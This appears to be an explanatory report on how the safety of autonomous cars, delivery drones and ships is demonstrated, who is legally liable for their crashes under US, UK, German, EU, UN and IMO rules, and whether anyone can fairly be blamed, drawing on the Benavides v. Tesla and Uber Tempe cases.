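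GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposed amendment to the guidance on how manufacturers should show that they meet the standard. They would have to explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver does, and allow for differences between countries. They could use a reference driver, such as the model Waymo applied in Santa Monica, or measure behaviour, for example by checking how much the car slows near parked vehicles. They could also combine methods, and the guidance would not presume that any one is better. If they use data on real drivers, they would have to select and interpret it appropriately, because a sample of all drivers includes careless ones.

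This flexibility means that a manufacturer may choose the method its car passes. In Santa Monica, the taxi compares well with a reference driver who starts at 17 mph, but it might not do well in a check of its speed outside a school. Comparing a car with a reference driver tests its response to an emergency, while checking its behaviour tests whether it could have avoided the emergency. The approval authority can question the manufacturer's choice, but it would be better to require both methods wherever pedestrians are likely to step out from behind something.

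The evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo says its safety case has to cover the system, the methods and measures used to test it, and the results. The goal is to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, which is a weaker claim than saying it poses no risk. The related global regulation, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, requires the safety case to show that the system can safely perform the whole driving task. It also requires the manufacturer to have a safety management system, tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and a way to monitor the cars after they go on sale.

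Each main claim in a safety case rests on narrower ones. A manufacturer might claim that its car protects children near schools. It could support this by claiming that the car recognises school zones, slows down when parked vehicles block its view, and brakes within a certain time when someone appears. Each of these narrower claims needs evidence, such as map checks, speeds recorded on the road, or track tests with a child-sized dummy, and stated assumptions, such as how fast a child might run. A reviewer can then see that fast braking in the track tests supports only the third claim.

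A written safety case helps outsiders find gaps, but it can also persuade its authors too easily. Waymo says it evaluates every software release before approving it, yet it approved the August 2025 release that led its cars to pass stopped school buses. Monitoring after release is therefore as important as the original argument. If a manufacturer claims in its safety case that its cars follow a rule and they then break it, the manufacturer should treat the claim as disproved until it has new evidence, even if nobody has been hurt.

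### Delivery drones and ships

Nobody seems to have published a comparison like Waymo's for delivery drones. Amazon's crashes in Oregon, the cable incident in Texas and the crash near Detroit cannot be turned into an accident rate without the number of flights. Amazon made 5,000 test flights before it resumed service in 2025, too few to reveal much about rare failures. Even if none had failed, the true failure rate could have been as high as 1 in 1,700 flights, at 95% confidence.

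The right human benchmark also differs, because a delivery drone usually replaces someone driving a car or van, not a pilot. If it replaces a five-mile car trip, the national road figures imply about one death for every 16 million deliveries. A drone company would need about 48 million deliveries without a death to show that it is safer. Zipline, which began delivering medical supplies by drone in Rwanda in 2016, had made about two million deliveries by early 2026. Matching a van's safety would be harder still, because a van that carries 100 parcels spreads the risk of one trip over all of them.

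Waymo's results provide almost no evidence about whether a drone decides more safely than a person, because a drone, unlike a car, cannot simply stop when something goes wrong. The people most at risk are also underneath the drone, where its sensors may not be pointed.

For autonomous ships, the evidence comes mainly from trials and ships that still have crews. In 2022, the Japanese container ship Suzaku sailed about 790 kilometres between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay and back, almost entirely under automatic control. The Norwegian container ship Yara Birkeland entered commercial service the same year, with a crew aboard while its developers worked towards autonomous operation. These voyages show that the technology can work in real traffic, but not that it is safer than a human crew, because an ordinary crew would almost certainly have completed them without a collision too.

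Suppose crewed ships of a certain type each have one collision every 50 years on average. To show a lower rate with 95% confidence, autonomous ships would need 150 ship-years without a collision. Ten ships would take 15 years to reach that total. Waymo can collect enough data because it has thousands of similar cars that meet the same kinds of situation every day. Ships are fewer and differ more from each other, and a result for a small ferry on a fixed route would not apply to a tanker in a busy strait. Autonomous ships would also be compared with trained officers who can call on the rest of the crew for help, rather than with ordinary drivers.

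Researchers could learn sooner whether autonomous ships are safer than crewed ones by studying near misses rather than collisions. They could use AIS data to compare how closely the two kinds of ship pass other vessels in the same waters. Ships meet far more often than they collide, so a few months of traffic might show a clear difference. However, passing distance is only an indirect measure of safety. Software that turned away from everything early would score well on it, even if its turns put other ships in danger.

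## Who is legally responsible for the system's decisions

Even a system that crashes much less often than people do will sometimes injure someone, and courts and regulators then have to decide who is legally responsible. Criminal and traffic law determines who faces a fine, a driving ban or prison. Approval rules determine which vehicles may operate and what their makers must do to keep them approved. Civil law determines who compensates the victim.

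When software takes over work from a driver, pilot or ship's officer, the law moves some of that person's duties to a company or another named person, not to the software, which cannot pay damages or lose a licence. Florida's traffic law deems an automated driving system to be the "operator" of a car while the system is on. In practice, this means that a passenger is not the operator, and anyone who wants compensation still has to sue a person or a company. In California, police have been able since July 2026 to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

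### Benavides v. Tesla: a driver still in charge

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance feature that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, was standing beside the SUV with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

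McGee was the driver both legally and under SAE's scheme, but the court had to decide whether Tesla shared the fault. Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, reported that Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation before the trial. She allowed a claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly, partly because the risks might be hard to find in a manual that owners read on the car's touchscreen. McGee admitted to driving unsafely but testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision, so in Bloom's view his carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible.

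The jury also had to decide whether Autopilot's design was defective. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* contrasts the case with an earlier trial in which the jury found Tesla blameless for a fatal Autopilot crash whose driver had been drinking. The driver's side brought the earlier claim, whereas Benavides and Angulo had no part in the driving, so Tesla could not argue that they had caused the crash.

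In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver, McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Tesla therefore owes $242.6 million, nearly six times its share of the losses.

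Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that supports the appeal, lists it as pending. The Chamber objects to a legal duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. WLF (2026), a legal group also on Tesla's side, argues that a company that followed industry standards and worked to reduce the risks should not pay punitive damages.

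The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. If it does neither, they ask it to limit the punitive damages to three times the "net" compensatory damages. If "net" means Tesla's own share, the limit is about $128 million. Three times the full $129 million would be $387 million, well above the punitive damages the jury awarded.

Tesla's argument about reckless drivers is strongest when a driver ignores clear warnings and the product does not encourage them to. It is weaker when drivers predictably trust a feature too much, because the manufacturer can then prevent crashes by changing the design. The verdict applies an old rule, that two parties can both be at fault for one injury, to a car in which a person and a program share the driving. It does not make Tesla the driver. A Florida senator introduced a bill to limit the liability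 of companies that make such systems, but it died in committee in March 2026.

### What the UN adopted in June

A Level 4 car may have no driver to share responsibility, so approval rules for such cars place the duties on the manufacturer. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted identical rules for automated driving under two treaties, as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which differ in legal force.

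| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 agreement, 62 parties | 1998 agreement |
| Vote | Unanimous, with more than half of the parties voting | 13 countries in favour, including the US, China and Canada |
| Effect of an approval | Other countries that apply the regulation accept it | No mutual recognition |
| Next step | Becomes law unless too many parties object | Each country that voted for it starts its own process for adopting it |

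Regulation 185 is still in its six-month objection period, which began when the United Nations sent out the draft on 30 July, although news reports in June described the rules as adopted. It will enter into force when the period ends, at the end of January 2027, unless at least 13 of the treaty's 62 parties object. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation yet, is not bound by it.

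A UN official quoted by CTV News also expected the regulation to take effect in January. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives an expected date within about a month of July, which does not fit the treaty procedure.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, whereas under the 1958 system an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The global regulation will therefore bind American manufacturers only if the government writes it into those standards. China told the UN working group that its national regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

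Both texts place the same duties on the manufacturer, including producing a safety case and meeting the standard of a competent and careful human driver. The law firm Sidley points out that the draft global regulation forbids driving behaviour that causes a collision but sets no numerical limits on performance. A victim's lawyer will therefore seldom be able to show that the car exceeded a set limit. The lawyer may do better to compare what the manufacturer claimed in its safety case with what the car did.

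Mutual recognition also raises a question about enforcement. Switzerland asked whether a provision on approval authorities' powers applies to every authority that receives an approved vehicle, and the United Kingdom replied that it applies only to the authority that granted the approval. If a car approved in one country repeatedly breaks traffic rules in another, the second country may have to rely on the first to use those powers.

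National law, rather than either text, determines who pays after a crash and whether driverless cars are allowed. Britain and Germany have both written new laws on these questions.

### Britain: immunity for the person in the driving seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the driver's duties among several parties. Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, normally the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle can travel with nobody ready to take control, a licensed operator must oversee those journeys and deal with problems such as breakdowns.

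A person who sits where they could take control is the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, this person cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. If the car runs a red light or speeds, the regulator deals with the authorised entity and may fine it or withdraw its authorisation. The user-in-charge must stay fit to drive and remains responsible for matters the software does not control, such as insurance and whether children wear seat belts.

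The user's immunity continues after a takeover request, but only for a set transition period. If that period is 10 seconds and the user needs 12 to take control, the user is legally responsible for the last two, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 72 metres. The Act reduces this problem by requiring the car to deal safely with a user who does not respond. The studies of takeover times still matter, because a period that suits the average driver would leave the slowest drivers legally responsible for a car they do not yet control.

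Under a British law from 2018, when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the people injured, who do not have to wait until responsibility is settled. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. It may refuse to pay an owner who altered the software without permission or failed to install a safety-critical update they knew about.

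The regulator depends on the companies for most of what it knows about their systems, which is the weak point of this scheme. The Act therefore makes it a crime for them to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

Most of the Act still needs detailed regulations before it can take effect. In 2025 the government planned to start small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 and to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, nobody can yet rely on the immunity, and a person using a driver-assistance feature in Britain today is in the same position as McGee.

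### Germany: a technical supervisor and a keeper who pays

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. The law requires each vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch it off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. For example, a car stuck behind a broken-down lorry may propose crossing a solid line, which it may not do without approval. The supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously, but must respond when it signals that it needs a decision or has a fault.

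The technical supervisor is not a remote driver and does not take on a driver's full liability. A supervisor who carelessly approves a dangerous manoeuvre may have to pay damages, which the vehicle's insurance must cover. The victim's main claim is against the keeper, the person or company that runs the vehicle for its own purposes. German law has long made keepers strictly liable, so they must pay for injuries caused by the vehicle's operation even if they did nothing wrong. For automated driving, the law doubled the usual liability limit for deaths and injuries from €5 million to €10 million per accident.

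Under strict liability, victims can still claim compensation fairly easily when software replaces the human driver. In Germany, a pedestrian hit by a taxi could already claim from its keeper without proving that the driver was careless, and can also claim from the keeper if the taxi has no driver. The keeper must maintain the vehicle and arrange its supervision, and the manufacturer must assess its risks and protect it against hacking. These duties matter when the keeper or its insurer has paid the victim and wants to recover the money from someone else.

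### Software under the EU's product liability law

Insurers seeking to recover money from a manufacturer, and victims suing it directly, often rely on product liability. The EU's 1985 product liability directive left it unclear whether software alone was a product. A new directive expressly covers software, whether installed in a car or running on a remote server. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the old rules continue to cover earlier ones.

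The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but does not have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Approval under the UN rules helps a manufacturer argue that its car was safe, but is not a complete defence.

The directive also deals with products that change after sale. Under the old law, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. The directive removes that defence for defects caused by software updates under the manufacturer's control, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. It would cover a defect like the one in the Waymo update that led cars to pass stopped school buses, although that case happened in the United States. An update large enough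 to count as a substantial modification may also bring a car sold before the December date under the new law.

Proving a defect in a neural network could require months of expert work. Courts can therefore order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

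Unless national law removes this defence, manufacturers escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. A company might use the defence after its car failed to recognise an object that no test had included. The absence of such a test should rarely be enough on its own, because engineers have known for years that classifiers fail on unfamiliar objects, even if they cannot list those objects in advance.

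Only individuals can claim under the directive, and not for damage to property they use solely for work. A parcel company whose van is hit has to claim under other laws. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made negligence involving AI easier to prove, so each country's own law still governs those claims.

### Drones: from the pilot to the company

Under the 2016 US rules for small drones, known as Part 107, the remote pilot in command is still directly responsible for each flight and has final authority over it. The FAA's proposed Part 108, published in August 2025, would replace this arrangement for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight.

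Under the proposal, the company that holds the operating permit or certificate is responsible. It must name an operations supervisor, who is accountable for the safety of all its flights. Flight coordinators oversee the aircraft and can give simple commands, such as an order to land, but do not need an FAA pilot's licence. The drone's manufacturer must declare that the design meets accepted standards.

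Holding the company responsible instead of a licensed pilot is sensible when one person oversees 20 drones, because nobody can command 20 flights the way a pilot commands one. The company also decides how many drones each person oversees, when to update the software and whether to fly in a storm. The drawback is that a licensed pilot has a personal reason to refuse an unsafe flight, since the FAA can take away the licence. A coordinator without a licence may find it harder to refuse an employer, so it matters a lot whether the operations supervisor has the power to stop flights.

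The FAA's Part 108 rule is not yet final. On 3 December, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July and had a legal deadline of 7 December. The FAA missed its first deadline by almost a year.

The proposal would also weaken the rule that small drones yield to all other aircraft. Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to Part 108 drones in some circumstances. They would keep priority when arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport, in the busier classes of controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. A drone often cannot detect a non-broadcasting aircraft in time, so the change would fit the drone's duty to yield to what its sensors can do. However, the pilot of that aircraft may find it just as hard to see a small drone. The FAA reopened public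 comment on these provisions in January.

The EU already divides responsibility between a drone operator, usually a company, and a remote pilot. For flights that need an authorisation, the operator sets the procedures and must normally designate a pilot for each flight who is able to intervene. If no pilot can intervene, which is how the EU defines an autonomous flight, the operator must allocate the pilot's tasks in advance. The EU rules therefore keep a responsible pilot as long as a person can change the drone's course, whereas Part 108 would remove the pilot even though a coordinator can still give commands.

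A victim's compensation depends mostly on state law in the United States and national law in Europe. Germany, for example, makes the keeper of a drone strictly liable, as it does the keeper of a car.

### Ships: one human master

The law of the sea requires every ship to be in the charge of a qualified master and officers. The ship Code keeps this principle even when software navigates, by requiring each ship to have one human master at a time, who may be aboard or ashore.

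The master must be on board whenever anyone else is. A company that sends two technicians to repair an engine during a voyage must therefore send a master with them, even if the ship has been operating safely from shore. A new master needs enough time to understand the ship and its situation before accepting command, so a company could not properly transfer a ship to someone in another control centre seconds before a collision and then name that person as the master responsible.

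The International Maritime Organization (IMO) code for autonomous ships has been in effect since 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. IMO invites governments to apply it to cargo ships covered by the main international safety treaty, SOLAS, when other rules are impracticable or insufficient. It does not cover passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft or warships. A government can still make compliance a condition of registering an autonomous ship under its flag, which would bind the ship's owner.

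IMO plans a mandatory version of its voluntary Code, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032 together with a new chapter of SOLAS. Governments will first collect and analyse data from ships that use the voluntary Code. The date could change because the timetable includes a review of whether the mandatory text is ready.

IMO also expects companies that develop, deploy or operate the software to have mechanisms for accountability, and expects auditors to be able to trace the software to those companies. But the Code gives an injured sailor no right to sue any of them. It also gives autonomous ships no privileges over conventional ones, so a shipowner cannot excuse a breach of the collision regulations because software was steering.

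The ship's owner normally pays for the damage, as it does when a human officer makes a mistake. The Brussels Collision Convention of 1910, which still applies in many countries, divides liability by each ship's share of the fault. Owners can usually limit their total liability to an amount based on the ship's size. The master seldom pays, but may lose a professional certificate or face prosecution.

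### The same error in three collisions

Suppose a vehicle's software detects a person's craft in plenty of time but keeps reclassifying it and treating it as stationary, as Uber's software did in Tempe. The vehicle hits the craft, causing the victim losses of 500,000 euros or dollars. The victim was also partly at fault, for instance because the craft had no lights.

| | Driverless taxi in Germany | Delivery drone in the US under Part 108 as proposed | Uncrewed cargo ship at sea |
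|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Cyclist | Pilot of a light aircraft | Sailor on a yacht |
| Who normally pays first | The taxi's keeper or its insurer | The company that runs the drone | The ship's owner |
| What the victim must prove | The taxi's operation caused the injury | The company was careless, or had a defective drone | The ship was at fault |
| Named person with safety duties | Technical supervisor | Operations supervisor | Master |
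| Who else may have to pay | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The software developer |

The cyclist has the simplest claim. She has to show that the taxi hit her and what she lost, but not how the software classified her. If the court puts 20% of the blame on her for riding without lights, the keeper pays €400,000. The keeper's insurer may then sue the manufacturer and use the changing classifications as evidence of a defect.

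The pilot's claim depends largely on who had the right of way. Under today's rule the drone had to yield, so a jury might assign the pilot only 20% of the fault, and the pilot would recover $400,000. Under Part 108, a pilot who was not broadcasting a position might have to yield instead, and the same jury might assign the pilot 60%. In Texas, a claimant who bears more than half the responsibility recovers nothing, so the pilot could lose the whole claim because of the rule change, even though the software made the same mistake.

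The sailor has to prove fault, and the 1910 convention does not allow a court to presume it. Fault is easy to prove if the master ignored an alert or the owner sent the ship out with a known defect. It is harder to prove if everyone was careful and the software was wrong. A court could treat the software's breach of the collision regulations as the fault of the ship. It could also require that someone's carelessness led to the breach, in which case the sailor would have to prove a defect in the software instead. Few courts have had to decide this, and the voluntary Code does not settle it. A rule like Germany's for car keepers would settle it, but shipowners would then pay for some collisions that nobody could have prevented.

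Under the 1910 convention, ships that share the fault are jointly liable for injuries to third parties, so a passenger injured on the yacht could recover the full loss from the cargo ship's owner. Florida generally limits each defendant's liability to its own share of the fault, so Tesla owed a third of the total compensatory damages.

### What the logs have to show

The drone pilot and the sailor need evidence of what the software did, and the company they are suing usually holds it. A useful log records whether a person or the software was in control, how the software classified the other craft, which response it chose and whether an alert reached a person in time. Without those records, the company can blame the supervisor, who can in turn blame the software.

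The Benavides case shows why access to crash data matters as much as recording it. Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher later recovered it. In October 2025 Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek. Under the new EU directive, if a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence after a court order, its product is presumed defective, which gives the manufacturer a strong reason to preserve the data.

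The UN rules require automated cars to store safety-related data. The draft global regulation also calls for protection against unauthorised access and manipulation, according to Sidley. During the drafting, a working group agreed that stored images should cover the 7 seconds before a triggering event and the 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That window would have covered all 5.6 seconds that Uber's system tracked the woman in Tempe, but it could miss a remote assistant's wrong answer half a minute before a crash. German law partly addresses this by requiring records of when the technical supervisor approved a manoeuvre and which commands the vehicle received from outside.

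On ships, the logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct the whole operation, including remote control and automated decisions. IMO expects companies to keep them for at least 30 days and give them to the flag state and accident investigators on request. The Code does not give an injured sailor the same access, so the sailor may have to get a court order or wait for the investigators' report.

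Keeping data for thirty days is enough if the ship detects that it has had an accident, because the crew or the control centre can then protect the data. But the crew of a large ship can run down a small boat without noticing, and an uncrewed ship has no one on board who might see or feel the collision. If the software classified the boat as a patch of waves, it may record no incident, and the company could erase the evidence a month later without breaching the Code. The sailor has two years to bring a claim under the 1910 convention. Keeping the record of objects, classifications and decisions for that long would take far less storage than keeping all the video, and would preserve the evidence the sailor is most likely to need.

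## Whether anyone can fairly be blamed

A court can order a taxi company or a ship's owner to pay for a collision without finding that anyone behaved badly. But blame requires a person who did wrong, and such a person may be hard to find when software chose the manoeuvre.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that for some machines no such person exists. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

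1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody has that control or foresight over what a learning system does in a new situation.
3. So nobody deserves blame for the harm it does there.

Matthias starts from the usual division of responsibility for machines. The manufacturer describes in a manual what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it as described accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. This division fails for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold, because neither party can predict what it will learn.

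One example is a lift that adjusts its own program to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building told the lift to do it. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so Matthias does not regard them as ordinary product flaws.

The second premise is weaker for today's vehicles than for that lift. Waymo evaluates each software release before approving it to drive passengers. Its engineers cannot list every situation the software will get wrong, but they know a good deal about the kinds of mistake to expect.

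The Tempe crash is a poor example of a responsibility gap for the same reason. According to the NTSB, Uber's software did not allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, but Uber trained its human operators to watch for them. The company had therefore foreseen the hazard, even if it could not foresee that particular crossing.

### Blame for the decision to deploy

Engineers who cannot predict a particular mistake still choose whether to put the system on the road. According to *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the German research institute bidt, a company is negligent if it launches a system without being able to justify why it is dependable enough, even if it programmed the system as well as anyone could.

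Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but treats this as a different point. In another footnote, he dismisses performance statistics because they cannot guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But statistics provide the foresight that matters when deciding whether to deploy the machine.

Suppose tests suggest that a software release will have one serious-injury crash every 20 million miles, and the fleet drives 10 million miles a month. The company can expect such a crash about every two months, but cannot predict where. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have about four such crashes over the same distance, so releasing the software may well be justified. But if the company knew of a cheap fix and ignored it, it would deserve blame for the injuries the fix would have prevented, however low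 its overall crash rate.

Some accidents would still be nobody's fault. A company might test carefully, respond to every warning and still injure someone in a way that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. Matthias accepts that nobody is to blame, and that society bears the cost, when an ordinary remote-controlled Mars rover falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. If everyone took proper care with a learning machine, having nobody to blame seems no more troubling than it is with the rover.

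Several people can also share the blame. A jury that divides compensation must make the shares add up to 100%, as in the Benavides case, but moral blame has no such limit. If a manager orders an engineer to remove a safety check and the engineer knowingly complies, the manager's guilt does not halve the engineer's. Sharing blame is less satisfactory when 50 people each made a small, reasonable-looking decision, because each can sincerely blame the other 49.

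A third reply is to assign liability without blame, as Germany does when it makes a car's keeper pay. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but under strict liability someone can be legally liable without being morally at fault. For cases in which nobody seems responsible, *Closing the Responsibility Gap* (2025) proposes allocating responsibility according to people's prior control and the personal benefit they expected. A robotaxi passenger benefits from the ride but has almost no control over the software, whereas the company controls the software and earns money from the ride. The rule is a sensible way to decide who should pay, but it is less convincing as a test of blame, since earning money from a service is not in itself wrong.

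A victim's family may want more than money. Matthias describes a responsible person as someone who should be able to explain their intentions, or whom others can rightly resent. A company can provide an explanation from its logs even if nobody deserves resentment. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that much of the debate repeats older disputes about responsibility, including how much weight to give reactions such as resentment. Philosophers who disagree about that will also disagree about the responsibility gap, whatever engineers learn about the software.

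### The moral crumple zone

Blame that belongs to several people may fall on only one of them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The term compares a human operator, who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

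One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. American news reports focused on the pilots' errors, although Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor.

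Elish links this to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, whether or not people can reliably do so in that time. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot appears to have failed.

Not every accident produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. By the time the press reported them, months of inquiries had assigned the fault to the manufacturer, so the technicians escaped most of the blame. Elish expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when people look for a cause before investigators have found one.

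An essay published by AIhub extends the idea to the time before an accident, when the nearest human often does corrective work that prevents failures but the AI gets the credit for reliability. For example, a remote agent who answers a thousand questions correctly improves a robotaxi company's safety record, but the public will probably hear about the agent only after a wrong answer.

### The prosecution after the Tempe crash

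The only person prosecutors charged over the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe was Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat. Soon after the crash, the city's police chief told a newspaper that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the operator.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it asked another county to decide on charges. Polk (2019), the attorney for Yavapai County, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case. She gave no reasons for this conclusion. Polk also recommended an expert analysis of what the operator could have seen, because the collision video was probably misleading.

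Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to Shepardson. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging program on a work phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

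Vasquez had more control than the pilots in Elish's example. The NTSB found that she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond and prevent the crash. Attention fades during long monitoring, but she had placed her phone by the centre console at the start of the trip, so this was more than a momentary lapse.

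Uber had made such a lapse both more likely and more dangerous. Each test car carried two operators until autumn 2017, when the company cut this to one so that it could run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. In the checks they did make between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

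NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* identifies the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. The agency's chairman called the crash "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first, according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019).

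It therefore seems fair to blame Vasquez, but not only her. Uber knew that some of its operators used their phones, and it could have kept the second operator or checked the recordings. The outcome fits Elish's account because the only person convicted of a crime was the one with the least influence over how Uber ran its tests. This does not prove that prosecutors should have charged the company, since poor management is not always a crime and Polk's reasons are unknown.

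### A master who answers for the software

A ship's master who supervises an uncrewed ship from a control centre ashore could have even less control. Suppose software handles lookout, collision avoidance and engine monitoring. Another ship approaches head-on, both ships are making 15 knots, and the software alerts the master only when they are 3 nautical miles apart, 6 minutes before they would meet. If the turn has to begin at least 4 minutes before they meet, the master has only 2 minutes to complete a task that takes 7 minutes.

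Under the ship Code, the master is responsible for the ship throughout. But blaming the master for failing to turn in time would be unfair, because nobody could have turned in time. The master could fairly be blamed only for an earlier choice, such as accepting command after several similar alerts had come too late. The company might deserve more of the blame if it had set the alert distance or assigned the master too many ships.

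In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) examines an advanced draft of the Code and argues that requiring human oversight and control seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship. Friedman also questions whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice.

A person can have the power to override software without using it, so the contradiction is not strictly logical. The practical problem is more serious. If the rules assume that people are "always able and prepared" to take over, investigators may too easily conclude after a collision that the master should have done so. They should first establish whether the master had the time and information to act.

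There is still a good case for naming one responsible person. A drone pilot who could lose a licence, or a ship's master who could lose a certificate, has a personal reason to question the software's limits before setting out. *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency* also argues that a decision made with AI loses moral legitimacy if it leaves no recognisable person who can explain, apologise or repair the harm, even if the technology does more good overall.

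Uber's test programme supports this view. At the time of the crash, it had no safety division and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations was responsible for that in addition to running operations. A dedicated safety manager might have objected when the company removed the second operator from each car. Uber put two people back in each car after the crash.

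A ship's master, like a drone company's operations supervisor, needs the power to stop unsafe operations. A master who would be dismissed for delaying a voyage or demanding more staff lacks that power in practice and is there mainly to take the blame.

Fear of punishment can also keep problems hidden. Uber encouraged operators to report their own and their colleagues' violations, but its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a car. No colleague reported Vasquez. No one can know whether any of them had noticed, but a colleague who had would have had a strong reason to keep quiet.

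### Meaningful human control

People can fairly be held responsible for an autonomous system only if they have enough control over it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing. Having a person present or giving them a button to press is not enough alone to meet either condition.

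Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It was usually right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Testing for tracking therefore means asking what the system would do if the relevant facts changed and everything else stayed the same. A car that stops for a school bus because children may be crossing should also stop if the bus is an unusual colour.

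The reasons do not have to be those of the person in the car. A driverless taxi should respond to the reasons behind traffic law, even if its passenger is in a hurry. Changes to the road can help meet the condition, as can better software. For example, a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still meet it on a road that keeps cyclists in a separate lane.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If the engineers know the system's limits but think its operator is responsible, while the operator accepts responsibility but overestimates the system, neither meets the condition.

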